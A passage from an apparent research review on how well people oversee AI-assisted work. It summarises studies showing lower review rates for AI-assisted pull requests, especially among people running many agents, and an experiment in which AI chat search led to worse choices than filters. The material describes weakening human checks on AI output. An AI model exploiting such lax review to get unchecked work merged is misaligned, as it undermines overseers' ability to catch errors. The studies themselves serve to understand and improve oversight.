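The comparison over time also mixes different kinds of work. Developers decided when to adopt AI and what to use it for. The gains were larger in newer code repositories and almost absent in the oldest ones, and the extra pull requests were disproportionately for new features and bug fixes. If a fault in a new feature affects fewer customers than a fault in old, central code, the revert rate could stay flat even if review got worse.

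The target may also have affected the reviewers, because holding up a colleague's change held back the number the company was trying to double. This resembles the model in which a worker bears the effort of checking while the employer bears much of the harm from a missed error. He et al. could not separate the effect of this pressure from that of the volume of work, because the announcement reached everyone on the same day.

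### Who still reads the code

Public repositories suggest that lighter review of AI-assisted code extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use.

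That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests a small number of very active people produced it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%. But colleagues reviewed only about half of these contributors' pull requests in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can explain only part of the low rate.

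*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Among these, requests from people with little or no responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The reverse was true when people worked without AI. Maintainers would normally check outside contributors' work more closely, so this looks like carelessness, unless those contributors used AI mainly for small, safe changes.

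*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Pull requests from all five agents it studied merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five attracted more comments. The paper interprets the comments as a sign that reviewers engaged more actively, but some may not have come from people. At the company that He's team studied, automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments, so a pull request can have many comments even if few people have read it.

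### Effort that goes into asking

Merged code leaves some evidence of how it turned out, but most logs don't show how much better a person could have chosen. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, came closer to measuring this with an experiment that imitates a real ticket website. Residents of New York and New Jersey searched several thousand real events in New York City and picked the one they would most like to attend. Some had a chance to win tickets to the event they picked, which gave them a reason to choose well.

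The researchers randomly assigned people to search for events using ordinary filters for date and type, an AI chat, or filters combined with an AI search box. All three methods drew on the same events and returned the same list for the same query. Participants then stated how much their chosen event was worth to them, under a pricing method that made it in their interest to answer truthfully. The study needed no gold label because each person was the authority on what they would enjoy.

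People with only the chat did worst. Those with the combined version valued their chosen event about 22% more. There was no clear difference between the combined version and filters alone. Chat users also spent 26% more time per session. The AI model used made no detectable difference, even between an older small model and two newer, more capable ones.

Allu and Kagan give two reasons. First, chat users had no menu of what was available, so they asked for what they already had in mind. Their requests were often too narrow, and often for types of event that the catalogue didn't contain. Second, they put their effort into writing requests and waiting for replies, then often took one of the first results instead of examining the list. Both habits were associated with lower valuations.

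The random assignment shows that the chat interface caused the worse choices, but it doesn't show how much each habit contributed. People who took an early result may have cared less about the tickets from the start.

These participants chose among events that an AI had retrieved, not outputs it had written. Still, an overseer who asks a chatbot for ten plans must similarly divide their effort between refining the request and reading the plans. In the sums experiment, students tended to miss good options near the bottom of the screen because they stopped before reaching them. Chat users may stop even sooner if they have already lost patience while refining the request.

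The chat's disadvantage relative to filters appeared mainly among people who were browsing. Those looking for a particular artist, team or venue did equally well with both, presumably because they could recognise the right result as soon as they saw it.
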